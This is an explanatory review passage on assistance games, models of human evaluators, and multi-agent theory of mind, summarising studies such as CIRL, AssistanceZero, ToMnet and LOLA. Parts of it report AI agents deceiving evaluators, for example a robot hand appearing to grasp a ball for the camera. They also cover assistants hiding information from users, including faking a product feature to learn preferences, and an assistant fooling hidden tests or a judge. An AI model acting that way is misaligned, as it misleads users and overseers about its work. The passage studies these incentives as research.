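*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The reward is $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the machine's actions, and $\theta$ is the person's objective. Both players know the machine's initial probability distribution over $\theta$. They act in turn or at the same time, and each sees what the other does. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

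Here, a score is only evidence about $\theta$, whereas in RLHF it is the agent's reward. If Maria wanted accuracy, the machine gets no reward for an invented citation, even if she praises it. The machine also doesn't adopt her preferences as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself.

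Uncertainty about $\theta$ gives the machine a reason to ask the person what she prefers. In one example, she needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the machine can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to $\theta=0.9$ and $\theta=0.1$. Without asking, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 in either case. If it knew $\theta$, it could make 90 of the right item, worth $90\times0.9=81$. The answer is therefore worth 31, and the machine should ask if the drawbacks of asking amount to less than that. If it already assigns 95% probability to $\theta=0.9$, it can make 90 paperclips for an expected 77.4, and the answer is worth only 3.6.

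An agent may have a reason to let a person stop it. Suppose a plan gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 otherwise, so going ahead is worth 1 on average. If the person can tell whether the plan is good and will block a bad one, waiting for her decision is worth 7 on average. An agent with a fixed reward function only loses reward when someone stops it, but in an assistance game a stop command gives the agent information about the reward.

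How much the machine should defer to the evaluator depends on how reliable she is and how sure it is that the plan is good. If her verdict is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, waiting is worth $7-13e$, which is better than going ahead unless she errs more than 46% of the time. A machine that is 99% sure the plan is good should stop waiting once she errs more than about 2% of the time. A machine that is overconfident about what she wants will therefore defer too little.

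The person has a reason to teach the machine. In the office-supplies example, she first makes two items while the machine watches. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. Alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a machine that expects people to maximize immediate value would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 and the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, although this maximizes immediate value only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach, even if the usual algorithms assume they won't.

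### Models of models

A person choosing a lesson has to estimate what the machine believes. The machine has to estimate her estimate to interpret the lesson, and so on without end. *Level-k reasoning* stops this regress at a fixed depth. A level-0 player acts as if alone, and each player above that assumes the other is exactly one level below.

An *interactive POMDP* allows for more uncertainty about the other agent. In an ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), an agent cannot see the true state, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible states. In the interactive version, the distribution also covers possible models of the other agent. Each model includes that agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent.

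The number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with each layer of reasoning about someone else's beliefs. Dividing three units of probability among six possible states gives 56 beliefs, as in the maze with the hidden keys. If an agent divides three units in the same way among the 56 beliefs someone else might hold, there are 30,856 possibilities. One more layer gives about 4.9 trillion.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a simpler way to solve assistance games. Because $\theta$ is the only thing the human knows that the machine doesn't, the best policies need to track only the state and the machine's belief about $\theta$. The game then reduces to a single POMDP, whose number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible objectives. The POMDP is still hard to solve, and the reduction assumes that the two players could agree on their policies in advance,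 which people and machines usually can't.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the players learn to coordinate over many rounds. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10}\times5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Their algorithms avoid searching them all, and in the long run earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The guarantee applies when the person also follows the prescribed learning algorithm.

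### What a compliment means

What an agent infers from feedback can depend heavily on its model of the evaluator. Suppose a system gives Maria a report with a summary and a chart. She is equally likely to want only the summary or to want both, and the feedback form lets her praise only one thing. She praises the summary. How likely is it that she doesn't want the chart?

| How the system thinks she chose her comment | Chance of this comment if she wants only the summary | Chance if she wants both | Probability that she wants only the summary |
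|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption, except that the comment is true | equal | equal | 1/2 |
| At random among true comments | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| By how informative it would be | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |

In the first row, the system uses only the literal content of the comment. Praise for the summary is true in both cases, so it learns nothing. The last row assumes that Maria imagines such a literal reader and chooses each comment in proportion to the probability that this reader would then give to what she really wants. If she wants both, praising the summary would leave the reader at 1/2 and praising the chart would make the reader certain. She therefore praises the summary one time in three. If she wants only the summary, she has only one true comment to make. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants only the summary is

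$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac13}=\frac34.$$

If Maria actually picks a true comment at random, the probability that she doesn't want the chart is 2/3, and the strategic reading is overconfident. That overconfidence can lead the system to the wrong action. Suppose the penalty is 2.5 for dropping a chart she wants and 1 for keeping one she doesn't want. The system should then drop the chart only if it is more than 71% sure that she doesn't want it. At 2/3 it should keep the chart, but the strategic reader is sure enough to drop it.

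Further layers make this worse. If Maria expects a reader who already interprets her strategically, and the system takes that into account, the probability rises to 5/6. The next layer raises it to 7/8, and it approaches 1 as layers are added. A system that followed the reasoning to its limit would be certain that she doesn't want the chart, even though she would have made the same comment half the time if she wanted both and chose at random.

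### Teachers and pragmatic readers

People who choose actions partly to inform a learner are being *pedagogic*, and a learner who interprets their actions with this in mind is being *pragmatic*. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a fixed point, where the person's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them are consistent with each other, instead of working through the levels of reasoning one by one. Their simulated person follows the Boltzmann model, but the value of each action includes its effect on the robot's beliefs.

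In one kitchen example, a robot wrongly thinks a person is making salad when she wants soup. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe learns too little from her waiting to help with the soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same behaviour but reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

With four possible recipes and fairly reliable choices ($\beta=5$), the pragmatic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard method, in which the person ignores what the robot is learning. With much noisier choices ($\beta=1$), the pragmatic pair's success rate fell to 29% and the standard method's to 24%. The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so these results show how much the method can help when the model is right.

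There can also be more than one fixed point. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button could stand for the blue object, but it could also stand for the red one, provided both players expect it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the more obvious convention, and that robots will need some way to do the same.

Learned agents can benefit too. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained artificial teachers and learners, and scored each pair by multiplying the learner's accuracy at inferring goals by its accuracy at reaching them. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner scored 0.62, compared with 0.15 for a naive teacher and a literal learner. A pragmatic learner with a naive teacher scored 0.52, so most of the gain didn't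 require a pedagogic teacher.

### When the evaluator isn't teaching

Real people are less predictable teachers. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone who isn't teaching, or the reverse. Their literal robot, which corresponds to the second row of the table, assumes that people choose among equally good actions without thinking about the learner.

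Call someone who does choose this way a literal person. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where a person and a robot share a payoff, the four possible pairs rank as follows from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person
2. a literal robot with a pedagogic person
3. a literal robot with a literal person
4. a pragmatic robot with a literal person

The proof compares each pair with the next. A pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with her as a literal robot does. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with her as a pragmatic robot does. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. Which robot is better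 overall still depends on how many people teach and how well.

Milli and Dragan tested this on data from sixty people who had moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or costing two points. Some played only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot had to work out which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was correct. The literal robot did better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

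The literal robot did better partly because only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's barely changed. That drop was too small to explain the literal robot's lead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help. Milli and Dragan prove that better predictions can lead to worse inferences. In their counterexample, the learner wrongly assumes that two kinds of people are equally common, and the less accurate model of their behaviour happens to correct for that mistake.

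Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic robots on other grounds. They consider a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one stage, a person who wants the first shape has to place the next block at the side, while a person who wants an L can place it at the side or on top. If the robot starts with probability $b$ that she wants the first shape and sees her place a block at the side, a literal reading raises this to at most

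$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

At equal odds this is 2/3, as with the compliment. If $b$ starts at 0.2, it rises only to 1/3, and the robot goes on to build the L. Below $b=1/3$, nothing the person does at that stage can stop it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot *incorrigible* in the short term, meaning the person can't correct it.

They give the robot three layers of reasoning. It imagines a person who acts alone, a robot that learns from that person, and a second person who chooses actions with that robot in mind. It then interprets what it sees as the second person's choice. They prove that this is optimal for a class of games in which one action can reveal the goal, so more layers would add nothing. When the robot sees a block at the side, it now builds the first shape, whatever it believed before.

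Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That is compatible with Milli and Dragan's result, because people can have control without using it. Someone who wants an L and places a block at the side without thinking about the robot may now get the wrong shape. The pragmatic robot is a better choice for people who know how it will interpret them.

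### What would the evaluator award if she knew?

An agent can also model the evaluator as someone who gives rewards on the basis of uncertain beliefs. An online post, *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, describes an agent of this kind. The evaluator sees the same actions and observations as the agent. The agent assumes that she:

1. starts with some beliefs about the state of the world, which the agent doesn't know;
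2. updates them by Bayes' rule as observations arrive;
3. draws one possible history of the world from her current beliefs, and awards whatever that history would be worth to her.

The agent uses the rewards to infer the evaluator's initial beliefs and her *utility function*, which gives the value she places on each history. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the world as it really is. This means it maximises what she would award if she knew the true state.

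In the robot hand example, the hand may be holding a ball or hovering in front of it. The agent and the evaluator both see the front camera's picture, but they may start with different beliefs about what such pictures show. If the evaluator is 80% sure that the hand is holding the ball, the agent would expect her to award 1 for a grasp 80% of the time and 0 otherwise. If the agent itself thinks the hand is probably hovering, it gains nothing from her mistake, because its objective depends on where the hand is. It has a reason to move the hand in front of a side camera, since it can learn more about her values from her rewards when she knows what she is rewarding. The post conjectures, but does not prove, that the agent would therefore not try to deceive her. The construction covers every world that a computer could simulate, so nobody could run it as written.

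A reader objected that the evaluator might now deceive the agent. Suppose an agent can take a short route over an old bridge. A safe crossing is worth 1 to the evaluator and a collapse is worth −2. The agent thinks the bridge is 90% likely to hold, so it values the crossing at 0.7 and goes ahead. The evaluator thinks the bridge is only 30% likely to hold, so she values the crossing at −1.1. If she gives rewards as though a collapse were worth −20, the agent will also value the crossing at −1.1 and stay off the bridge. A rational evaluator can therefore have a reason to misreport her values or her beliefs.

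The author agreed but didn't think this was a big problem, replying that people would be wise to report their values honestly rather than assume they know something the AI doesn't. This is good advice if the agent's beliefs about the bridge are better than the evaluator's. It is less convincing during training, when the agent may be wrong and the evaluator may have good evidence of that. An agent that expected her to exaggerate could discount her rewards, but it would then need a model of how she models it.

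The author also doubted that every assistance game has a pair of policies that are best responses to each other. The standard game has one because the players share both a prior and a reward, so neither can gain by departing from the best joint policy. Such a pair may not exist in the games considered here because the agent and the evaluator can start from different beliefs, and so may disagree about what to do even when they want the same thing.

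### Hiding information for the evaluator's benefit

An assistant often sees things that the person it is helping doesn't. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever hide information from her. They define an action as *interfering with observations* if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative view.

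Sometimes the assistant should reveal more, even when this exposes its own failures. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she can see whether the installation worked, so she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average.

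Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for an assistant to hide information from a person. The first is to communicate what the assistant knows. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and the assistant can see which are compatible with her other software but can't send her a message. Its best move is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. This leaves out information, but if she knows the assistant always does this, she learns more from the shorter list because she knows every version on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies for the assistant and the person in which the assistant never interferes with what she observes, if interference is judged by its whole policy rather than by individual actions. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to hide individual facts if it can send her unlimited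 messages.

Another reason is to find out what she wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processing and only a little about who made its main processor. She has to choose between two machines that differ only in who made the processor. The assistant will later make a similar choice for her and needs to know her stronger preference. It can make one machine look as if it were built for graphics and watch which one she picks. This is much closer to a lie than the shortened list. The assistant doesn't need to do it if she can tell it her preferences or if they have agreed on a code. The example counts against the intuition that an agent learns most about someone's values when she sees the world accurately, but it is not a counterexample to the conjecture in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, because the evaluator behaves differently there.

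The assistant may also hide details to protect her from her own mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two options for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells her which is better, and the full manual also tells her by how much. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when 7 is at stake but only 73% of the time when 1 is, for an average of 3.86. The difference comes only from the Boltzmann assumption that people make more errors when less is at stake. The calculation doesn't include the explanation Emmons and colleagues suggest, that a long manual is easier to misread. Someone who remembered which option was better would do equally well with the summary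 or the manual.

Their simulation combined several of these effects. A person chose among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She saw one number for each product, and the assistant saw the other number for some of them. The assistant could also hide products from her. When it had no private information, hiding anything lowered the average reward. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the products, which left her only one to choose.

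Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities from what she sees. Most users don't know the policy and can't tell whether an assistant left something out for their benefit. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose any interference and let users override it.

### An assistance game with $10^{400}$ goals

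Earlier experiments with assistance games mostly used small grids and about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger game, set in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant can see what the person does but not the plan. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10 and has ten block types, which allows over $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

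PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned not to build. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Their network predicts the block type at each position in the finished house, the person's next action, the value of the current situation and a good action for the assistant. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and pick an action.

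The assistant also needed a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with an expert helper, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The model they chose combined imitation of the recorded players with planning. They then compared three kinds of assistant over 1,000 houses that had not appeared in training:

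| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next action, like autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with a human expert, in varying order. On a 5-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They were also impressed by how it responded to corrections, since it often removed the other wrong blocks after a person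 had removed one or two.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF but didn't compare the two. They argue that RLHF is hard to apply here because it usually compares single responses, and people can't easily say whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The imitation baseline learned from only nine sessions of expert help. The assistant also trained on rewards that the simulator calculated from the true plan, so it never had to learn from an evaluator who had misread its work. Its training didn't require explicit nested beliefs either. It learned to respond to one fixed model of a person, although that model may have picked up some teaching behaviour from the sessions with a helper.

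One proposal for language models is to simulate a user with a hidden task and have another model judge at the end whether the assistant completed it. If the task were to write code that passes hidden tests, the assistant would have a reason to look for bugs even if the user never noticed them. This incentive depends on the quality of the tests or the judge, because an assistant that could fool them would still score well.

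*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language models that can both talk with a user and act. The possible objectives are written in ordinary language, and the reward arrives only at the end of the task. The assistant decides when to ask for clarification by estimating what an answer would be worth. For realism, its model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user it talks to, so it must make this decision using a partly wrong model.

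## What has multi-agent reinforcement learning shown?

Most assistants in assistance games start with a model of the person that a designer wrote or fitted in advance. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn in the same environment, and each may have to work out how the others behave. An agent can learn to predict the others from their past behaviour, guess what type of partner it has and respond to that type, or calculate how its own actions will change what the others learn. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used small networks in simple games, so their scores are out of date, but the problems the agents had with unfamiliar partners are still relevant to modelling human evaluators.

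### Learning to predict strangers

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to watch agents in small grids and predict their next moves. One part of the network reads an agent's past episodes $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ and condenses them into a list of numbers, the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{char}}=\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(\tau_j).$$

Another part takes the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode and produces a second list, the embedding $e_{\text{mental}}$. A final part combines both lists with the current state of the grid and outputs a probability for each possible action. ToMnet has no access to the agents' rewards or code. It trains on many different agents, so its weights come to encode what the agents have in common, while the embeddings encode what is specific to the agent it observes.

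In one experiment, each agent got nearly all its reward from one of four objects. A fifth of the agents also received a large penalty for every step, so they usually took the closest object. If ToMnet was shown an agent making a long trip to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take a nearby one again. Baker and colleagues' model produced similar inferences from the student's walk past the Korean food truck, but it used a formula for sensible action, while ToMnet learned from examples.

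Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a false-belief test. The agents now had memory and could see only the five-by-five area around them. Each had to visit a marked square before collecting its favourite object, and when it reached the square, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that had passed its favourite object on the way and was too far off to see the swap would head back to the old location. ToMnet saw the whole grid, including the swap, but still predicted that such an agent would turn back. It also predicted that an agent close enough to see the swap would be much less likely to do so. A network that tracked only the object would have failed this test.

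ToMnet might have passed without representing what the agent had seen. Agents in these grids miss swaps because they are far away, so learning only that distant changes rarely affect an agent's next step would have helped ToMnet. Its predictions partly fit this explanation, because it expected distant swaps to have some effect even though the agents did not react to swaps beyond their field of view.

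Two further results make the simplest version of this explanation less likely. When Rabinowitz and colleagues mixed agents with different fields of view, ToMnet inferred from past episodes how far each could see and adjusted its predictions, which a single rule about distance for all agents couldn't do. The predictions also followed the same pattern when ToMnet's training included no swaps, so it hadn't just memorised how agents react to them. But a separate rule for each type of agent, such as "this one ignores changes more than two squares away", would still explain the results. A sharper test would keep the distance the same and change only whether the agent could see the swap, as when Murat passes the window.

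Another version of ToMnet predicted where an agent would report each object to be. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report their beliefs at every step and used these reports as the correct answers. They doubt this method will scale, because people rarely provide such a detailed record of their beliefs and nobody can predict someone's beliefs about everything. The reports also had no effect on what the agents did.

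### Partners who expect something else

ToMnet only watched, so its mistakes had no effect on the agents. In chess, an opponent who plays worse than expected only helps the other player. But when players share a reward, expecting too much of a partner can lower the reward for both. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. An agent chooses a branch of the game worth 8, expecting its partner to make the best move there. The partner makes the other move, and both get 1.

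Many game-playing agents learn through *self-play*, which means training against or alongside copies of themselves. In a cooperative game, the copies can develop conventions that nobody else knows. Carroll and colleagues describe an example from Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Agents that trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A person would probably take "red" as a hint about red cards.

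Carroll and colleagues tested the problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained two models to imitate the players. One served as a training partner for an agent, and the other stood in for a person in tests.

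Self-play agents did very well with each other but much worse with the simulated person, where they struggled even to match a simple imitation of human play. The agent that had trained with the human model did much better. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent ($p=0.01$) and than an agent trained in a small population of other agents ($p<0.01$). It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. This analysis left out games in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant ($p=0.06$).

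The self-play agents were rigid. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another they would move only one way around a ring, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Some people learned to stay out of the agent's way, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation.

The better agent may not have learned anything specific about people. The human model behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may have just prepared the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training in a population should also have made an agent more robust, but they didn't rule it out. The model's accuracy clearly mattered for another agent, which planned its moves in advance. It did well with an exact model of the simulated person, but often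 got stuck in loops with the other imitation model. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later found that imitation models for Overcooked didn't cover the full range of human play, so good results with a simulated person may not hold for real people.

### Does a more varied population help?

Researchers have since tried training agents with many kinds of partner. *Fictitious co-play* (FCP) uses self-play agents with different random starting points as partners, including copies saved at several stages of training, so some partners are still unskilled. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model to produce partners and adjusts it with a small amount of human data.

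In *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested whether training with a more varied population makes an agent better at working with new partners. They trained a "generalist" agent with each of five populations in six Overcooked kitchens, then paired it with new partners. They measured variety by how widely the populations differed in the sub-tasks they carried out, such as picking up onions.

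To measure theory of mind, they swapped the generalist's partner halfway through a game. A generalist that had adapted to its first partner should then do worse than if that partner had stayed.

| How the population was built | Variety of sub-tasks | Points lost after a swap | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random preferences for sub-tasks (HSP) | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Reward for varied actions (MEP) | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
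| Reward for varied trajectories (TrajeDi) | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Saved stages of self-play (FCP) | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Systematic search for different teams (QD) | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The most varied population produced the worst generalist. Across the five populations, the generalist's score had a rank correlation of −0.4 with variety and 0.7 with the points lost after a swap. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population helps when the generalist learns to model its partners by training with it, and they suggest making such modelling an explicit aim of training.

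Five populations are very few for such a conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.7 or higher would occur about 12% of the time. Without the most varied population, the correlation falls to 0.4. The test partners were also made with a method similar to the one used for the winning population, which may have given that generalist an advantage. The swap test shows only that something the generalist picked up from its first partner affected how it played with the second. That could be an idea of what the partner wanted or a movement habit, such as walking clockwise.

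### Matching a partner's depth of reasoning

An agent can also start with an explicit list of partner types and infer which type its partner is. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, with agents that ran on the language model Llama 3.3 70B and learned about their partners only during play. The types were depths of reasoning, like those of level-*k* players.

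In their simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time. Each gets 5 points if the choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- An order-0 player treats the partner's last choice as a fact about the environment, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 player expects an order-0 partner to switch, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 player expects an order-1 partner to stay, so it switches to B.

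Two order-0 players therefore keep switching together, and two order-1 players keep waiting for each other to switch, but an order-0 player and an order-1 player coordinate immediately. Mu and colleagues also used a version of Overcooked and counted the steps taken to finish the task, up to a limit of 100.

| Orders of the two players | Points over 15 rounds | Steps in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
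| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 50 |

Deeper reasoning helped only when it fitted the partner. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent that imagines a partner of each order and compares their predictions with what the real partner does. In one version, each order $k$ starts with a weight $w_k$ of 1, and after each round

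$$w_k\leftarrow w_k e^{-\ell_k},$$

where $\ell_k$ is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The agent picks an order at random in proportion to the weights and responds to that order's predicted move. If the partner switches to B in the first round, order 1 was wrong and its weight falls to 0.37. The agent then gives order 1 a probability of 16%, and orders 0 and 2 a probability of 42% each.

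This agent scored 70 to 73 points with partners of fixed order and 68 with a copy of itself. A version that always trusted the order with the best record did slightly better with most fixed partners but scored 0 with a copy of itself. Matching mattered less in a game with three options and a more random language model, where mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and matched pairs scored 47 to 74. In Overcooked with a mix of partners, the two adaptive versions needed 48 and 49 steps on average, but an agent from ordinary population training also needed only 49.

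In the simple game, the adaptive agent can't distinguish a partner with order-0 theory of mind from one with order-2, because both make the same moves. The best response to both is also the same, so an agent can coordinate perfectly with a partner while being wrong about how the partner thinks.

### Changing what the other agent learns

These methods look for a stable pattern in the partner's behaviour, but a partner may also be learning. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes the partner's learning into account.

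Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the weights of two agents' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and takes a step of size $\delta$ towards a higher return:

$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, and maximises its return *after* that step. To a first approximation, this return is

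$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The other agent's step depends on $\theta^1$, so the LOLA agent can influence it. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$, while treating the last gradient as constant, gives the update rule

$$\Delta\theta^1=\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{T}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2.$$

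The new term combines how much the first agent would benefit from a change in the other agent's policy with how much it can affect the direction of that change.

For example, suppose a café chooses the quality $x$ of its coffee, and a regular customer chooses how much to buy, $y$. The café earns $V^1=3y-x$, and the customer's benefit is $V^2=xy-y^2/2$. The naive gradient treats the customer's purchases as fixed, so better coffee only costs the café money. This gradient is −1, so the café lowers the quality. But the customer would learn to buy more if the coffee were better. The LOLA gradient includes this effect and equals $-1+3\eta$, so the café raises the quality if the customer's learning rate $\eta$ is above 1/3.

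Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the payoffs listed in *LOQA* (2024), two players who cooperate get −1 each and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Naive learners usually ended up defecting, for an average of about −2. Two LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate through tit for tat, in which each player copies the other's last move. Tit for tat serves each agent's own interest because its partner learns that it earns more reward by cooperating.

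The basic version of LOLA needs access to the other agent's weights, although Foerster and colleagues also made a version that estimates them from behaviour. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent tries to shape the other's learning without allowing for being shaped in return. LOLA models how a partner's policy will change, but it does not separately model what the partner believes about the world.

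### Scripts instead of beliefs

Beliefs may be unnecessary for many predictions. Someone who sees a pedestrian step onto a crossing can predict the next few seconds without knowing where the pedestrian is going or why. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use this idea in a method called ROTE. A language model writes many short Python programs that could explain an agent's behaviour so far. ROTE then weighs each program $\lambda$ by Bayes' rule:

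$$P(\lambda\mid h)\propto P(\lambda)\prod_i P(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda),$$

where $h$ is the history of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$. The action that a program predicts gets probability $1-\epsilon$, and the other actions share $\epsilon$. With six possible actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, a correct prediction counts as 0.9 and a wrong one as 0.02, so a single mistake makes a program 45 times less likely relative to one that got that step right. The most likely programs together predict the next action.

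Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid where agents followed ten scripts, such as patrolling or moving blocks of one colour. They compared it with an imitation network, a language model that predicted actions directly, and AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals, then uses inverse planning. ROTE was more accurate than all three, both for artificial agents and for ten people acting out the scripts. It predicted people's next moves about as well as 25 human observers did, although the observers were better at some tasks, such as predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. ROTE's programs also transferred to new grids better than the other methods did.

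The people in these tests were following scripts, which favoured a method that looks for them. ROTE also did best in a household simulator, where language models controlled the agents and could see only part of the home. But Jha and colleagues found that it did worse there when they forced its programs into a rigid sequence of states, and they suggest inverse planning might suit such settings better.

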